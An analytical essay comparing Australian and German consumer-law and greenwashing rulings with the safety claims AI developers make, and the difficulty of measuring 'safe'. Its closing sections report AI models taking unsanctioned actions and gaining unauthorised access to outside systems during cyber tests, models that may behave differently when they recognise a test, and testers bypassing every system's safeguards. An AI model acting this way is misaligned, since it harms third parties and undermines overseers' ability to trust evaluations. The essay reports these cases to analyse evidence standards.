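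Santos won partly because it had explained its terms, and an AI developer can explain its terms too. "Safe, meaning that it stayed below our limits for help with weapons" is a much narrower claim than "safe" alone. But the explanation has to reach the people who read the claim. A definition in the system card does little to inform a parent who sees only the advertisement.

One page can also have several audiences. The High Court's description of the test in the Botox case allows for a representative "member (or members)", and Justice Markovic rejected Santos's argument that she should imagine only one representative member. A claimant could therefore argue that a launch announcement misled parents even if business customers understood it. This makes it risky for a developer to copy a sentence from a technical report into a press release, because the sentence reaches new readers without the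 definitions that surrounded it.

### Praise and opinion

The law does not prohibit puffery, but the same package can contain both puffery and factual claims. On the Inhibox box, Self Care advertised "the most potent, cumulative facial relaxing technology on the planet" and claimed that the cream could make wrinkles 63.23% less visible within four weeks. Few buyers would expect anyone to have tested every such technology on the planet, but the percentage implies that someone measured the cream's effect.

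"The future of safe AI" is probably puffery, but "our safest model yet" probably isn't, because it implies that the developer compared the model with its earlier ones. "The world's safest AI model" falls between the two. It resembles a restaurant's boast about its steak, but diners can judge a steak for themselves, whereas hardly anyone can check which model is safest. Developers run safety tests and publish the scores, so a reasonable buyer might well think that somebody had compared the results. A chart of those scores beside the claim would further weaken the defence that it was puffery.

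The Federal Court of Australia explained in the Santos case that an opinion generally cannot be proved true or false when it is expressed. But an opinion may convey two facts that a court can check, namely that the speaker genuinely holds it and has reasonable grounds for it. A developer that writes "we believe this model is low risk" might be misleading readers about its belief if its own safety team believes the opposite, or about its grounds if nobody has tested the model yet.

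The developer in that second example would not have a defence just because its claim turned out to be true. The court in the Santos case quoted an earlier decision in which a business had argued that its poor reasons for making its claims did not matter because the claims were true. The judges in that earlier case rejected the argument. They said that a statement may imply that the business had good grounds when it spoke, and that if it had none, it may simply be luck that the statement later proved true.

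Whether a statement counts as fact or opinion depends on how its audience would take it, even if the speaker sees it differently. Specialists know that a risk rating of "low" in a system card is a judgement, but a parent who sees "low risk" on a product page with no explanation is likely to take it for a finding, like a crash-test result. A claimant challenging the system card would have to show that the developer did not hold the opinion or lacked good grounds for it, while one challenging the product page might only have to show that the rating was wrong for the use the parent had in mind.

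### Headlines, fine print and disclaimers

Developers often put a confident safety claim in large type and its qualifications elsewhere. An earlier TPG case sets out the law on this. In 2010 and 2011 the company advertised unlimited broadband for A$29.99 a month on television, radio, billboards and buses. The advertisements stated much less prominently that customers also had to take a home phone line for another A$30 a month and pay a set-up fee. The trial judge imposed a penalty of A$2 million, but an appeal court overturned most of the findings and cut the penalty to A$50,000. It reasoned that people should take in the whole advertisement and that they knew companies often sold broadband and phone lines together.

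The High Court restored the original penalty. French, Crennan and colleagues (2013), in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v TPG Internet Pty Ltd*, contrasted TPG's audience with people calmly inspecting expensive furniture in a showroom. Nobody had asked to see TPG's advertisements, and many viewers would absorb only "the general thrust". TPG caused this by choosing which words to emphasise. It had considered an advertisement that gave every part of the package equal prominence but decided against it.

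It also did not matter that customers would learn the full price before they signed up, because the advertisement had already drawn them into what the judges called "the marketing web", and towards TPG instead of a competitor. TPG could not rely on customers' general knowledge either, because people who know that companies often sell two services together may not realise that a particular company is doing so now.

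The trial judge accepted that people read a brochure more carefully than a newspaper, so the text about the phone line in TPG's later brochures was likely to correct the headline. A system card is more like the brochure, since its readers have chosen to read a technical document. If a developer reports in the card that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests and notes nearby that all the requests were in English, most readers will probably see both. If the 99% figure appears in a video and the note about English only in the card, the developer's position is much like TPG's with its television advertisements.

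ChatGPT has long displayed a short notice near the text box warning that it can make mistakes. The notice would help OpenAI against a complaint that it had promised accurate answers, but much less against a complaint about a safety claim. According to Wigney and colleagues, who drew on earlier decisions, a qualification has to have the effect of "erasing whatever is misleading". "ChatGPT can make mistakes" suggests errors such as wrong dates and faulty sums. A parent would not learn from it that the chatbot might discuss methods of self-harm with a child, so it leaves a claim that the product is safe for teenagers intact. Users also see the notice only after they have opened the product, when an advertisement may already have persuaded them to try it.

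A better disclaimer would appear beside the claim and deal with the same subject. "Safe for teens" could become "We block most harmful content for teens, but some gets through", though that is really a different claim.

### When silence misleads

Silence alone is unlikely to mislead, as the Federal Court of Australia noted in the Santos case, citing its 2017 decision in Addenbrooke v Duncan. But silence misleads when the circumstances give people a reasonable expectation that the company would disclose a relevant fact if it existed.

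Addenbrooke invested about A$8 million in a coal company in 2010. A document promoting the share sale had said the money raised would "reduce third party debt and creditors". The company had devised the sale partly to fund the Obeid family's exit from its mining venture, and it sent A$25 million of the A$28 million raised to another company that was buying the family out. The trial judge found that the statement about debt, without further explanation, was false and capable of being seriously misleading, according to the Federal Court of Australia's account on appeal.

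The rule is older than that case. In 1992 the court upheld a finding against a seller of land who had let the buyers believe that there was nothing unusual about access to the property, when they would need a licence from a public authority. According to a passage from the decision reproduced in Australian Contract Law's *Demagogue v Ramensky*, there is "no such thing as 'mere silence'", because the meaning of silence always depends on its context.

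Miller v BMW shows the limits of the rule. Miller, an insurance broker, arranged a loan of nearly A$4 million from BMW's Australian finance company to pay for a client's insurance. The lender assumed that the policy could be cancelled, which would have made it good security for the loan. It could not be cancelled, and the client defaulted. Miller had sent the lender a copy of the policy, but nobody there read it. The High Court of Australia ruled in Miller's favour. Businesses negotiating with each other do not generally have to volunteer helpful information, and they have even less duty to protect an equally capable party from its own carelessness. A large company that receives a developer's full test results and ignores them would find it hard to complain afterwards.

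Members of the public are in a different position from a finance company. The judges gave the prospectus, the document a company publishes when it offers shares, as an example of a publication that can mislead the public by omitting important facts. A system card resembles a prospectus in that people read it to learn about risks. They could reasonably expect it to mention a serious failure that the developer had found. They would not expect a two-line app description to do so, although its statements might still be misleading.

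Industry practice also affects what people can expect, as the judges in Miller's case recognised. If most developers publish the results of attempts to get round a model's safeguards, readers of a card that omits them may infer that there was nothing bad to report. A developer could create the same impression by publishing such results for its last three models and dropping them for the fourth without saying so. An awkward consequence is that if the whole industry disclosed very little, customers would have less reason to expect disclosure and so weaker grounds for complaint.

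A claimant sometimes does not need to prove that readers expected to be told something. A literally true statement that leaves out something important may falsely convey that it is complete. "Testers could not get the model to explain how to make a nerve agent" would be such a statement if the testers had failed with typed requests but succeeded with photographed ones. The developer would be liable for what it had published, whether or not readers normally expect to hear about photographs.

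Honest belief does not excuse a false statement, but the reason for an omission can matter. The older Act, which applied in Miller's case, treated an omission as conduct only if it was "otherwise than inadvertently". A developer that deliberately left an alarming result out of its system card would meet that test. A developer that overlooked the result might not, although it would still have to answer for any reassuring conclusion it had published without it.

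## What greenwashing rulings in Australia and Germany required

Judges have much more experience with environmental claims than with claims about AI. Buyers care whether a product is green, just as parents care whether a chatbot is safe, and neither can do much to check. Courts in Australia and Germany have acted against companies over green claims, but they differ on how to treat unclear wording.

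### Plastic that had never been in the ocean

Between June 2021 and July 2023, Clorox Australia sold kitchen and garbage bags under its Glad brand with the words "50% Ocean Plastic Recycled" on the front of the packaging. The bags were blue and the packaging showed a wave, but none of the plastic came from the sea. At least half of the resin came from waste in Indonesian communities with no formal waste management, up to 50 kilometres from the shore. The rest of each bag was non-recycled plastic, dye and a processing aid.

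The ACCC sued in April 2024. Clorox admitted breaching sections 18, 29 and 33 of the ACL, and in April 2025 the Federal Court ordered it to pay A$8.25 million. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Clorox Australia Pty Limited*, Justice Neskovcin (2025) explained how Clorox came to use the phrase. Its supplier, Oceanworks, used "ocean plastic" as a general term for plastic with some connection to water. The term covered "high seas" and "nearshore" plastic, which came out of the sea, and "ocean bound" plastic, which came from land near the coast. When a New Zealand retailer asked what was in the bags, Oceanworks confirmed to Clorox that essentially none of the material had come from the ocean. Clorox therefore knew this, but regarded its "ocean bound" plastic as a kind of ocean plastic.

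Few shoppers would have known how Oceanworks classified its plastic. In the ACCC's *Clorox ordered to pay $8.25m in penalties for misleading ocean plastic claims*, chair Gina Cass-Gottlieb said Clorox had not thought enough about what "ocean plastic" meant to an ordinary consumer. A developer also relies on a definition most customers have never seen when it calls a model "safe" because the model stayed under the limits in the developer's own safety framework.

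A note on the back of Clorox's packaging, in smaller type and printed sideways, correctly explained where the plastic came from. During 2022 the company added "Made using 50% Ocean Bound Plastic" to the front, but kept the old headline above it in larger letters. Clorox and the ACCC agreed that neither the note nor the new line corrected the headline. A shopper who noticed the words "ocean bound" would still have had to work out that they described plastic that had never reached the ocean.

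The American parent company described the bags more accurately in its annual report to investors, which called them "ocean bound plastic recycled trash bags" and referred to waste "at risk of becoming ocean pollution". An AI developer could easily end up in the same position if it writes a careful system card for specialists and a looser slogan for everyone else.

At least two senior managers had noticed the problem before the launch. They wanted the front of the packaging to describe the plastic as ocean bound, "so as to never mislead the consumer". The company's leaders agreed to the change but postponed it until after the launch, because repackaging the finished stock would have caused a delay. The leaders also had market research in which consumers understood the design to mean "ocean recycled". A developer that tests its slogans on users before a release may be creating similar evidence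 of how people understand them.

Clorox admitted the breaches, so Justice Neskovcin did not have to settle a dispute about the meaning of "ocean plastic". The case is better evidence of what the ACCC will pursue and what penalty a judge will approve than of how a court would interpret a contested term.

### How the judge assessed the penalty

The ACCC and Clorox jointly proposed the A$8.25 million penalty, and the judge, Neskovcin, had to decide whether it was appropriate. Such a penalty is mainly meant to deter the company from doing the same thing again and other companies from copying it. Clorox had made a pre-tax profit of only A$365,614 on the bags and estimated that it had lost money after advertising costs. The penalty was more than twice its revenue from the bags. The judge considered that enough to stop a business of comparable size from treating the penalty as an acceptable cost.

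She also took the parent company's resources into account. Clorox Australia employed about 60 people and had annual sales of around A$120 million, while its parent had sales of more than US$7 billion. So a frontier developer with a small Australian office could not expect a penalty scaled to that office.

The legal maximum gave her little guidance. Clorox accepted that it had made the claim again each time it supplied a product or a shopper looked at one, and it had sold more than 2.2 million products. For the last part of the period, the maximum for each breach was the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit the company gained, or, if the court could not work out that benefit, 30% of its adjusted turnover over the relevant period. Multiplying these figures by millions of breaches gives a meaningless total. A safety claim on a popular web page would raise the same problem. According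 to the ACCC's *A guide to making environmental claims for business*, the A$50 million figure has since risen to A$100 million for conduct on or after 28 March 2026.

The judge considered more than financial harm. Shoppers had lost the chance to choose a cheaper bag or one with a real environmental benefit, and competitors that described their products accurately may have lost sales. False claims also make people less willing to believe true ones. She regarded a false environmental claim as particularly serious where consumers have "limited or no access to information to test the accuracy" of it, and that reasoning applies at least as strongly to AI.

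Several facts counted in Clorox's favour. It had cooperated early, had no earlier breaches, and genuinely believed that the bags would help to reduce plastic in the ocean. A developer's sincerity would be no defence, but it could similarly reduce a penalty imposed under section 29 or 33.

The court also banned Clorox from repeating the claim unless it was true, and made it run a compliance program for three years, publish a correction and contribute A$200,000 to the ACCC's costs.

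Other companies have faced lighter consequences. Chambers' *Not so GLAD* contrasts the case with that of MOO Premium Foods, a yoghurt maker that made similar claims. The ACCC accepted a court-enforceable undertaking from MOO and did not seek a penalty. De'Longhi also gave an undertaking after the ACCC challenged its description of a gas in its portable air conditioners as "environmentally friendly". Ecolex's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v. De Longhi Australia Pty. Ltd* (2026) records that the company agreed to change its advertising to avoid unqualified claims.

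### The ACCC's eight principles

In December 2023 the ACCC published a guide to making environmental claims. It had searched company websites for misleading claims the year before, and more than 150 businesses, consumer groups and other interested parties had commented on a draft. The guide explains what the law requires and what the ACCC considers good practice. Departing from one of its principles does not by itself break the law, because a court would still have to find that the claim was misleading.

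The table pairs each principle with an example from the ACCC's current web guidance. The last column contains invented statements about AI.

| Principle | The ACCC's example | A comparable statement about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Make accurate and truthful claims | A cosmetics label promises that the product "does not harm the environment", but only the bottle is recycled | "Cannot be used for harm", about a model that refuses most harmful requests |
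| Have evidence | A chocolate seller says that its cocoa causes no deforestation without knowing where its supplier buys it | "Trained only on safe material", when the developer has not examined the data it bought |
| Don't hide important information | An airline says it is "reducing emissions", but uses cleaner fuel on under 1% of flights and expects its total to rise | "Harmful answers are falling", when they fell in English but rose overall |
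| Explain conditions | A shop advertises recyclable cups that customers can recycle only in its own bins | "Safe for teens", when that depends on a parent switching on the controls |
| Avoid broad claims | "Green", "eco-friendly" and "sustainable" | "Safe" or "responsible", with no further explanation |
| Use clear language | "Reusable" cutlery lasts for about a week | "Red-teamed", on a page for families |
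| Avoid misleading images | A recycling symbol may suggest that the whole product and its packaging are recycled | A shield beside the model's name suggests that an outside body has certified it |
| Be open about the transition | A business that cannot yet cut its emissions tells customers that it is offsetting them | "We can't yet prevent every harmful answer, so we also monitor for misuse" |

The principle on evidence would probably be the hardest for developers to follow. The ACCC regards independent scientific evidence as the most credible and wants businesses to make their evidence easy for consumers to find. But developers run many of their own safety tests, and they have good reasons to withhold some results, since a full record of how testers obtained instructions for a weapon could help someone build one. They could still publish the number of attempts, the success rate and the name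 of any outside tester.

The ACCC objects to words such as "environmentally friendly" because almost every product does some environmental damage. "Safe" has much the same problem when it describes a chatbot that will answer questions on nearly any subject. Companies do not always lose when they use such words, though. Corrs' note on the guide was titled *‘Clean’ is out, robust evidence is in*, but Santos later successfully defended its use of "clean energy" to describe natural gas.

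### Sunscreen, carbon offsets and ethical funds

A pending case may show how an Australian court deals with a broad claim when the company fights it. In mid-2025 the ACCC sued Edgewell, which owns Banana Boat and Hawaiian Tropic, for calling its sunscreens "reef friendly". The ACCC's *Banana Boat and Hawaiian Tropic owner in court over alleged greenwashing claims* describes claims on websites, social media and in retailers' catalogues. Some Hawaiian Tropic packaging also carried a coral logo. According to Allens' *Clean up green claims or risk facing regulatory scrutiny* (2025), the ACCC relies on the same sections of the ACL as it did against Clorox.

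Edgewell used the phrase because the sunscreens did not contain two ingredients known to damage reefs, but the ACCC alleges that they contained others that also harm marine life. AAP's *Major sunscreen brands accused of reef greenwashing* reported that the case involves more than 90 products and that Edgewell intends to defend it. Zanker (2026), in *Australian Consumer Law Update*, still listed it among current proceedings in March 2026, and a tracker kept by the law firm Peters & Peters lists it as "ongoing".

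The Edgewell case may be the closest Australian comparison for a claim that a model is "safe". Edgewell ruled out two known hazards and then used a phrase that seems to cover every hazard. A developer does something similar if it tests whether a model helps with weapons and cyberattacks, then calls it safe without naming those dangers. A ruling against Edgewell would make that practice harder to defend, though the result could depend on how much Edgewell knew about the remaining ingredients.

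Parents for Climate, an advocacy group, sued EnergyAustralia, a large electricity and gas retailer, over its "Go Neutral" energy plans, and the two settled in May 2025 before a judge could rule. Under the plans, EnergyAustralia bought carbon offsets to match the emissions from customers' energy use. An offset is a payment for a project, such as tree planting, that is meant to remove or prevent an equivalent amount of emissions elsewhere. EnergyAustralia acknowledged that offsets do not prevent or undo the harm caused by burning fossil fuels, and apologised to customers who had found its marketing unclear. The settlement shows that a campaign group can obtain a public concession without the ACCC, but it does not bind any court.

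The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) has won three penalties for misleading claims about ethical investment, under financial services law that works in much the same way as the ACL:

- Mercer, a pension fund trustee, had to pay A$11.3 million in 2024 because its "Sustainable Plus" options held shares in fossil fuel, alcohol and gambling companies that it had claimed to exclude.
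- Vanguard, an investment manager, had to pay A$12.9 million in 2024 because it had said that it screened a bond fund against ethical criteria when nobody had screened many of the bond issuers.
- Active Super, a pension fund, had to pay A$10.5 million in 2025 because it held investments in areas such as gambling and coal that it claimed to have ruled out.

The Vanguard case is the most useful comparison for AI because it concerned a claim about what had been checked. The fund screened its investments, but the screening covered much less of the fund than investors had reason to believe. A developer that says it "tests its models for child safety" could mislead people in the same way if it tests only its main chatbot but also sells several other products built on the same model.

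### Germany and the "climate-neutral" fruit gums

In February 2021, the sweet maker Katjes advertised in *Lebensmittel Zeitung*, a German food trade newspaper, under a headline that meant roughly that its sweets tasted good to the climate too, according to the report on Mondaq. The advertisement said that Katjes had been producing everything in a climate-neutral way since 2021. Production still caused emissions, but the company supported climate projects to compensate for them, according to DW's *German court rules against 'climate neutral' fruit gum ad* (2024). A logo in the advertisement directed readers to a partner company's website for more information.

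The Wettbewerbszentrale, an association that polices unfair competition, sued under the UWG, Germany's Act against Unfair Competition. German courts had disagreed about such claims. *Unique selling point oder leere Floskel* (Geschonneck, 2024) reports that a court in Schleswig did not consider how a company became climate-neutral to be essential information, while a court in Stuttgart required an explanation on the advertisement itself. In the Katjes case, the appeal court in Düsseldorf had sided with the company and accepted the link.

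On 27 June 2024, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases, reversed that decision. *The "klimaneutral" decision of the German Federal Court of Justice* (Kutschke and Lersch, 2024) calls this the first supreme-court ruling on the subject. The judges started from the fact that "climate-neutral" can mean either that a company avoided emissions in production or that it produced them and paid for offsets. The difference matters to buyers because avoiding emissions does more for the climate than offsetting them, and the judges held that avoidance takes priority.

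They then applied a principle that German courts already used for health claims. The risk of misleading people is especially high when a company advertises with environmental terms, so the public needs more explanation than usual. A company that uses an ambiguous environmental term must state its intended meaning in the advertisement itself. Katjes had not done so, and an explanation on a website that readers could reach from the advertisement was not enough.

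The Düsseldorf court had thought that readers of *Lebensmittel Zeitung*, who work in the food trade, would know about offsets. The Federal Court of Justice held that they, like consumers, could understand the term in either sense. This is a problem for a developer that expects business customers to know what "safe" or "aligned" means, because readers can know that a word has several meanings without knowing which one the company intended.

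The court ordered Katjes to stop using the claim and to reimburse the association for the cost of its warning letter. It did not impose a penalty. A company that disobeys such an order can be fined up to €250,000 for each violation, but a first misleading advertisement costs much less in Germany than it cost Clorox in Australia.

The court has since backed Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, in a dispute over environmental advertising. The agency had issued a prohibition order under an EU arrangement that lets national consumer authorities help one another. The judges rejected every objection to the agency's procedure, and their decision is final. The agency sees the result as a further sign that the court looks at advertising from the consumer's point of view.

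### Offsets that did not last long enough

Katjes could have met the court's requirement by printing a short explanation. Two regional courts went further and examined whether the offsets could support the claim.

The environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe sued the drugstore chain dm for labelling some of its own-brand products "climate-neutral" and "environmentally neutral". In July 2023, a court in Karlsruhe ruled against dm, finding that it had not given customers enough information about how it reached neutrality. The judges also doubted that forest protection could make a product climate-neutral, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for much longer than the project would protect the trees. "Environmentally neutral" promised even more, because customers could take it to cover every kind of environmental damage, and dm had compensated for only some kinds.

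The Frankfurt am Main Regional Court applied similar reasoning to Apple on 26 August 2025, in another case brought by Deutsche Umwelthilfe. Apple had advertised three models of its smartwatch online as its "first CO2 neutral product", according to Pohlmann & Company's *Greenwashing allegations*. Apple relied partly on offsets from eucalyptus plantations in Paraguay, but the leases on 75% of the land were due to end in 2029 with no guarantee of renewal, as MLex's *Apple cannot advertise its watches as CO2 neutral, German court rules* (2025) reports. The judges thought consumers would expect the offsets to last much longer, until 2045 or 2050 according to heise online's *Greenwashing accusations with the Watch*. Public debate in Germany often refers to those years, and under the Paris Agreement countries aim to balance emissions and removals in the second half of the century.

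The judges read Apple's "neutral" claim as covering the period to 2050 because consumers would assume it did, even though the advertisement had not promised that the trees would stand that long. They then checked whether Apple's contracts supported that reading. A court could treat a safety claim the same way. If subscribers would assume that "safe for teens" also covers next month's version of a chatbot, the developer would need a reason, when it made the claim, to think that version would be safe too.

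Apple told reporters that the ruling had "broadly upheld our rigorous approach to carbon neutrality" and declined to say whether it would appeal, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Germany court rules Apple Watch cannot be advertised as CO2 neutral* (2025). Peters & Peters' *German Court restrict Apple from advertising smartwatches as ‘carbon neutral’* (2025) lists the case as "ongoing". The Karlsruhe and Frankfurt judgments come from courts of first instance and carry less weight than the Katjes ruling. A higher court might accept the general approach but choose a shorter period than the Frankfurt judges expected.

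### The European ban on neutrality claims based on offsets

EU legislators have now settled much of this argument for consumer products. Directive 2024/825, whose rules have applied since 27 September 2026, adds to the list of commercial practices that EU law always treats as unfair. One addition is claiming, based on offsetting, that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on greenhouse gas emissions.

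Under this entry, a company may not make a climate claim about a product to consumers if the claim rests on offsets, even with a careful explanation beside it. A court therefore does not have to decide how consumers understand "neutral" or how long a forest will stand. The company may still call a product climate-neutral if that is true of the product's actual emissions, from raw materials to disposal. It may also advertise that it pays for climate projects, so long as it does not mislead people about them.

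The ban covers dealings with consumers, so it would not necessarily have caught the Katjes advertisement, which ran in a trade newspaper. The Federal Court of Justice's rule therefore still matters for advertising between businesses. It also matters for ambiguous terms unrelated to offsets.

The Directive also restricts vague terms. A company may not describe a product as "environmentally friendly", for instance, unless it can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance or it specifies the claim "in clear and prominent terms on the same medium". "Climate-friendly packaging" is too general, but a statement that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources is specific enough. Like the judges in the Katjes case, the legislators wanted the explanation to appear where people read the claim.

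There is no equivalent entry for AI safety. To write one, legislators would need to identify a kind of evidence that never justifies the word "safe", just as they decided that offsets never justify "climate-neutral". They might choose a developer's own tests with no outside check. But such tests can be thorough, and banning developers from mentioning them could leave the public with less information about the models.

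### What happens when a term has two meanings

Australian and German judges reached different results on similar wording. Santos described its hydrogen as "zero-emissions", and Katjes described its sweets as "climate-neutral". Both companies were counting offsets, which they had explained or mentioned elsewhere, not beside the claim.

| Company | Disputed term | Meaning that suited the company | Where readers could find that meaning | Result |
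|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clorox | "Ocean plastic" | Plastic collected on land near a coast | Smaller print on the same packaging | Breach, which Clorox admitted |
| Santos | "Zero-emissions hydrogen" | No net emissions after offsets | Related terms and earlier climate reports | No breach |
| Katjes | "Climate-neutral" | Emissions compensated by offsets | A website named in the advertisement | Breach |

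In the Santos case, Justice Markovic settled on one meaning, a net figure, and the shareholder group lost because it had based its case on the literal meaning. The German judges accepted that readers could understand "climate-neutral" in either of its two meanings, and required Katjes to make clear in the advertisement which one it meant.

In Australia, someone challenging a safety claim therefore has to identify the false impression it gave and persuade the court that reasonable readers might form it. In Germany, a claimant challenging an environmental term can largely make their case by showing that the term has two significantly different meanings and that the advertiser did not say which it intended.

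Vagueness alone does not protect a company under Australian law. If a court finds that reasonable people could understand a term in two ways, one of them false, a real chance of misleading somebody is enough to breach section 18. The Clorox packaging breached the law even though it carried an explanation. Santos benefited from a finding that its words had one meaning, but another judge might have found otherwise.

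The Katjes advertisement might well have survived in Australia. The company could have argued that everybody knows a sweet factory uses energy, so "neutral" must refer to some kind of balancing. An Australian judge could have accepted that, just as the High Court assumed that buyers of a wrinkle cream would not believe its effect lasted as long as an injection's. But the ACCC could have made the good counterargument that many shoppers might believe a factory runs on renewable energy. Santos would have had more trouble in Germany, because a passage about offsets in an older report does not explain "zero-emissions" to readers of a new one.

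The difference in audience explains only part of this. Santos was addressing investors, who can be expected to read more of a long document than a shopper reads of a label, but Katjes was addressing professionals too.

### Whether the German rule could cover "safe AI"

German judges developed the strict rule for environmental claims by comparing them with health claims. In two decisions from 1988, about an environmental label and recycled paper, the Federal Court of Justice said environmental claims needed similar treatment because appeals to the environment stir strong feelings, companies use unclear terms, and most people know little about the science.

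All of this is true of AI safety. Parents worry about what a chatbot might say to their children, "safe" has no agreed meaning, and few customers understand how developers test a model. The meanings of "safe" also differ at least as much as those of "climate-neutral", and a parent would care a great deal about the difference.

A court has reasons to hesitate before requiring an explanation every time "safe" appears in an advertisement. Companies use the word about locks, cars and bank accounts, so the exception would replace the ordinary test, under which judges ask how a reasonably well-informed consumer would understand the whole statement. A developer could also point out that the EU's legislators wrote special rules for environmental claims and did not extend them to AI. That argument is not very strong, because the German courts had developed their strict approach long before the Directive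 existed.

The existing rule may already cover some safety claims. A developer that advertises a chatbot as safe for people with depression is making a health claim, so the rule should apply. "Safe for teens" is less certain, but a court could reasonably treat it as a health claim if the advertisement mentions self-harm or emotional wellbeing. A claim that a model is safe because it will not help with cyberattacks has no obvious connection with health, so a court would have to extend the rule to cover it.

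Even under the ordinary German test, an advertiser that uses an ambiguous phrase is generally responsible for each meaning that a significant part of the audience could reasonably take from it. A developer with evidence for only one meaning of "safe" therefore already runs a risk. The strict rule would also require the developer to state its intended meaning in the advertisement itself. The word "safe" with a link to a system card would probably not meet that requirement. A phrase such as "tested for help with weapons and cyberattacks" would at least let readers know what the developer had examined.

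A German case would not need an injured customer, because certain associations can sue under the UWG. Simmons & Simmons' *New German rules on "green" advertising* notes that these associations have been particularly active against environmental claims, and the Wettbewerbszentrale took the Katjes case to the Federal Court of Justice. An association testing the rule on AI would do best to choose an advertisement aimed at families, because the argument from health is strongest there and the audience is least likely to read a system card.

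## Why "safe" is harder to test than "CO2-neutral"

A developer that prints its definition of "safe" beside the claim, as the Katjes ruling might require, still needs evidence that its model meets that definition. In the Apple Watch case, the judges could compare the end dates of some leases with how long consumers would expect the trees to stand. Evidence about an AI model seldom allows such a simple check.

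| | "CO2-neutral" watch | "Safe" chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and standard | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, counted under published standards | No agreed unit; each developer chooses its own dangers, tests and limits |
| Product | Production emissions stay the same after the sale | Behaviour changes with updates, safeguards and what users type |
| What matters | The total | Often a rare but severe failure, which an average can hide |
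| Who holds the evidence | The company and its suppliers, though outsiders can inspect some projects | Almost entirely the developer |
| Outside certification | Accredited auditors and carbon registries | A few reviewers, working on terms agreed with the developer |
| Reaction to the test | None | The model may recognise a test and behave differently |

### Units, versions and rare failures

Companies measure emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts methane and other gases according to how much they warm the planet. Standards such as the Greenhouse Gas Protocol set out what a company has to count. Accountants may still disagree about a factory's total, but they are measuring the same thing.

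Safety testers have no standard unit like the tonne of CO2. One tester may count any crash diet a chatbot gives a teenager as a failure, while another may count only diets that could put somebody in hospital. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026), a comment published by Oxford University, describes an urgent need for better ways to measure the safety of advanced AI.

Even a precise number may not settle whether a model is safe. In an exercise on biological risk, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model was below its next danger threshold, but asked what higher number would have crossed it and called such ratings "a function of vibes".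 This criticism would matter if a court asked what grounds the developer had for the rating.

A developer can also change a chatbot overnight, or sell the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, had extra safeguards that blocked certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted customers, had looser ones. If Fable 5.1 refuses a dangerous request in a test, that is weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 would refuse it too.

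The evidence can change without a new version. In the same document, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Clorox accepted that it had repeated its claim each time a shopper looked at the packaging. By the same reasoning, a developer that leaves an old rating on its website keeps making the claim and must still have grounds for it.

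A model's safety also depends on what users type. The UK government, announcing the first trends report by its AI Security Institute (AISI), acknowledged that testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they tried. The testers took minutes to find a general way past one generation of safeguards and several hours for a later one. Those findings would support a claim that safeguards are harder to bypass than before, but not a claim that they cannot be bypassed.

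A climate claim is about total emissions, so a company whose factory emits slightly more than expected can compensate by buying a few more offsets. But a thousand good conversations can't compensate for one in which a chatbot coaches a child in self-harm.

The measured rate of a severe failure also depends heavily on where testers look for it. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models.

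Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts from its own testing and training and found four other incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The first figure is 21% and the second is about one in 120 million. Neither is the rate at which a paying customer would see such behaviour, so a developer that published either without describing the setting could easily mislead people.

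Anthropic held all those transcripts and still nearly missed one of the incidents. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a group of transcripts that came to light in August, while the company was assembling records for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. The fourth incident was in that group. An outsider can check satellite pictures for a missing forest, but would have had little chance of finding the fourth incident. If Anthropic had assured customers in July that there were only three incidents, the assurance would have been wrong, even if its staff sincerely believed it.

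### Courts have ruled on disputed carbon accounts

Carbon accounting is less exact than the table suggests. According to Climate Case Chart, EnergyAustralia told customers that the emissions from its "Go Neutral" energy were "cancelled out" or "negated". Parents for Climate objected to both the wording and what the offsets achieved. It argued, Lawyers Weekly reports, that an avoidance credit takes nothing out of the atmosphere. Such a credit pays for something like a wind farm, which prevents other emissions, while the carbon dioxide from the customer's own gas stays in the air. The prevented emissions have to be estimated, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the wind farm.

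The parties settled, so no judge decided who was right, but judges have decided other disputed climate claims. In the Santos case, which Mondaq describes as Australia's first on forward-looking climate statements, Justice Markovic had evidence from experts on both sides about making hydrogen from gas. The Frankfurt judges could rely on Apple's leases.

A court can therefore rule on a claim without an undisputed standard. Experts could give evidence about a developer's safety tests in much the same way.

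Disagreements about AI safety would usually be more basic, though. EnergyAustralia and its critics could agree on what a tonne of carbon dioxide was while arguing about whether an offset had saved one, but two AI experts might not agree on what counts as a failure. They would also need to test the right version of the model. By the time a case reaches court, the developer may have replaced both the model and its filters, and tests of the new ones would be weak evidence about the product the customer used. A developer that expects to defend its safety claims should keep the old version.

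### What a thousand clean tests support

Suppose a developer wants to advertise a chatbot to families. Its testers hold 1,000 conversations in which a user who appears to be 15 asks for ways to self-harm. The chatbot never provides any.

Let p be the share of such conversations in which the model would fail. Each conversation has a 1 − p chance of going well, so the chance that 1,000 independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% if p is 0.3%, and smaller if p is higher. So if all 1,000 go well, the failure rate is no more than about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Statisticians use a shortcut called the "rule of three", which estimates this upper limit after a run of tests with no failures by dividing three by the number of tests. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

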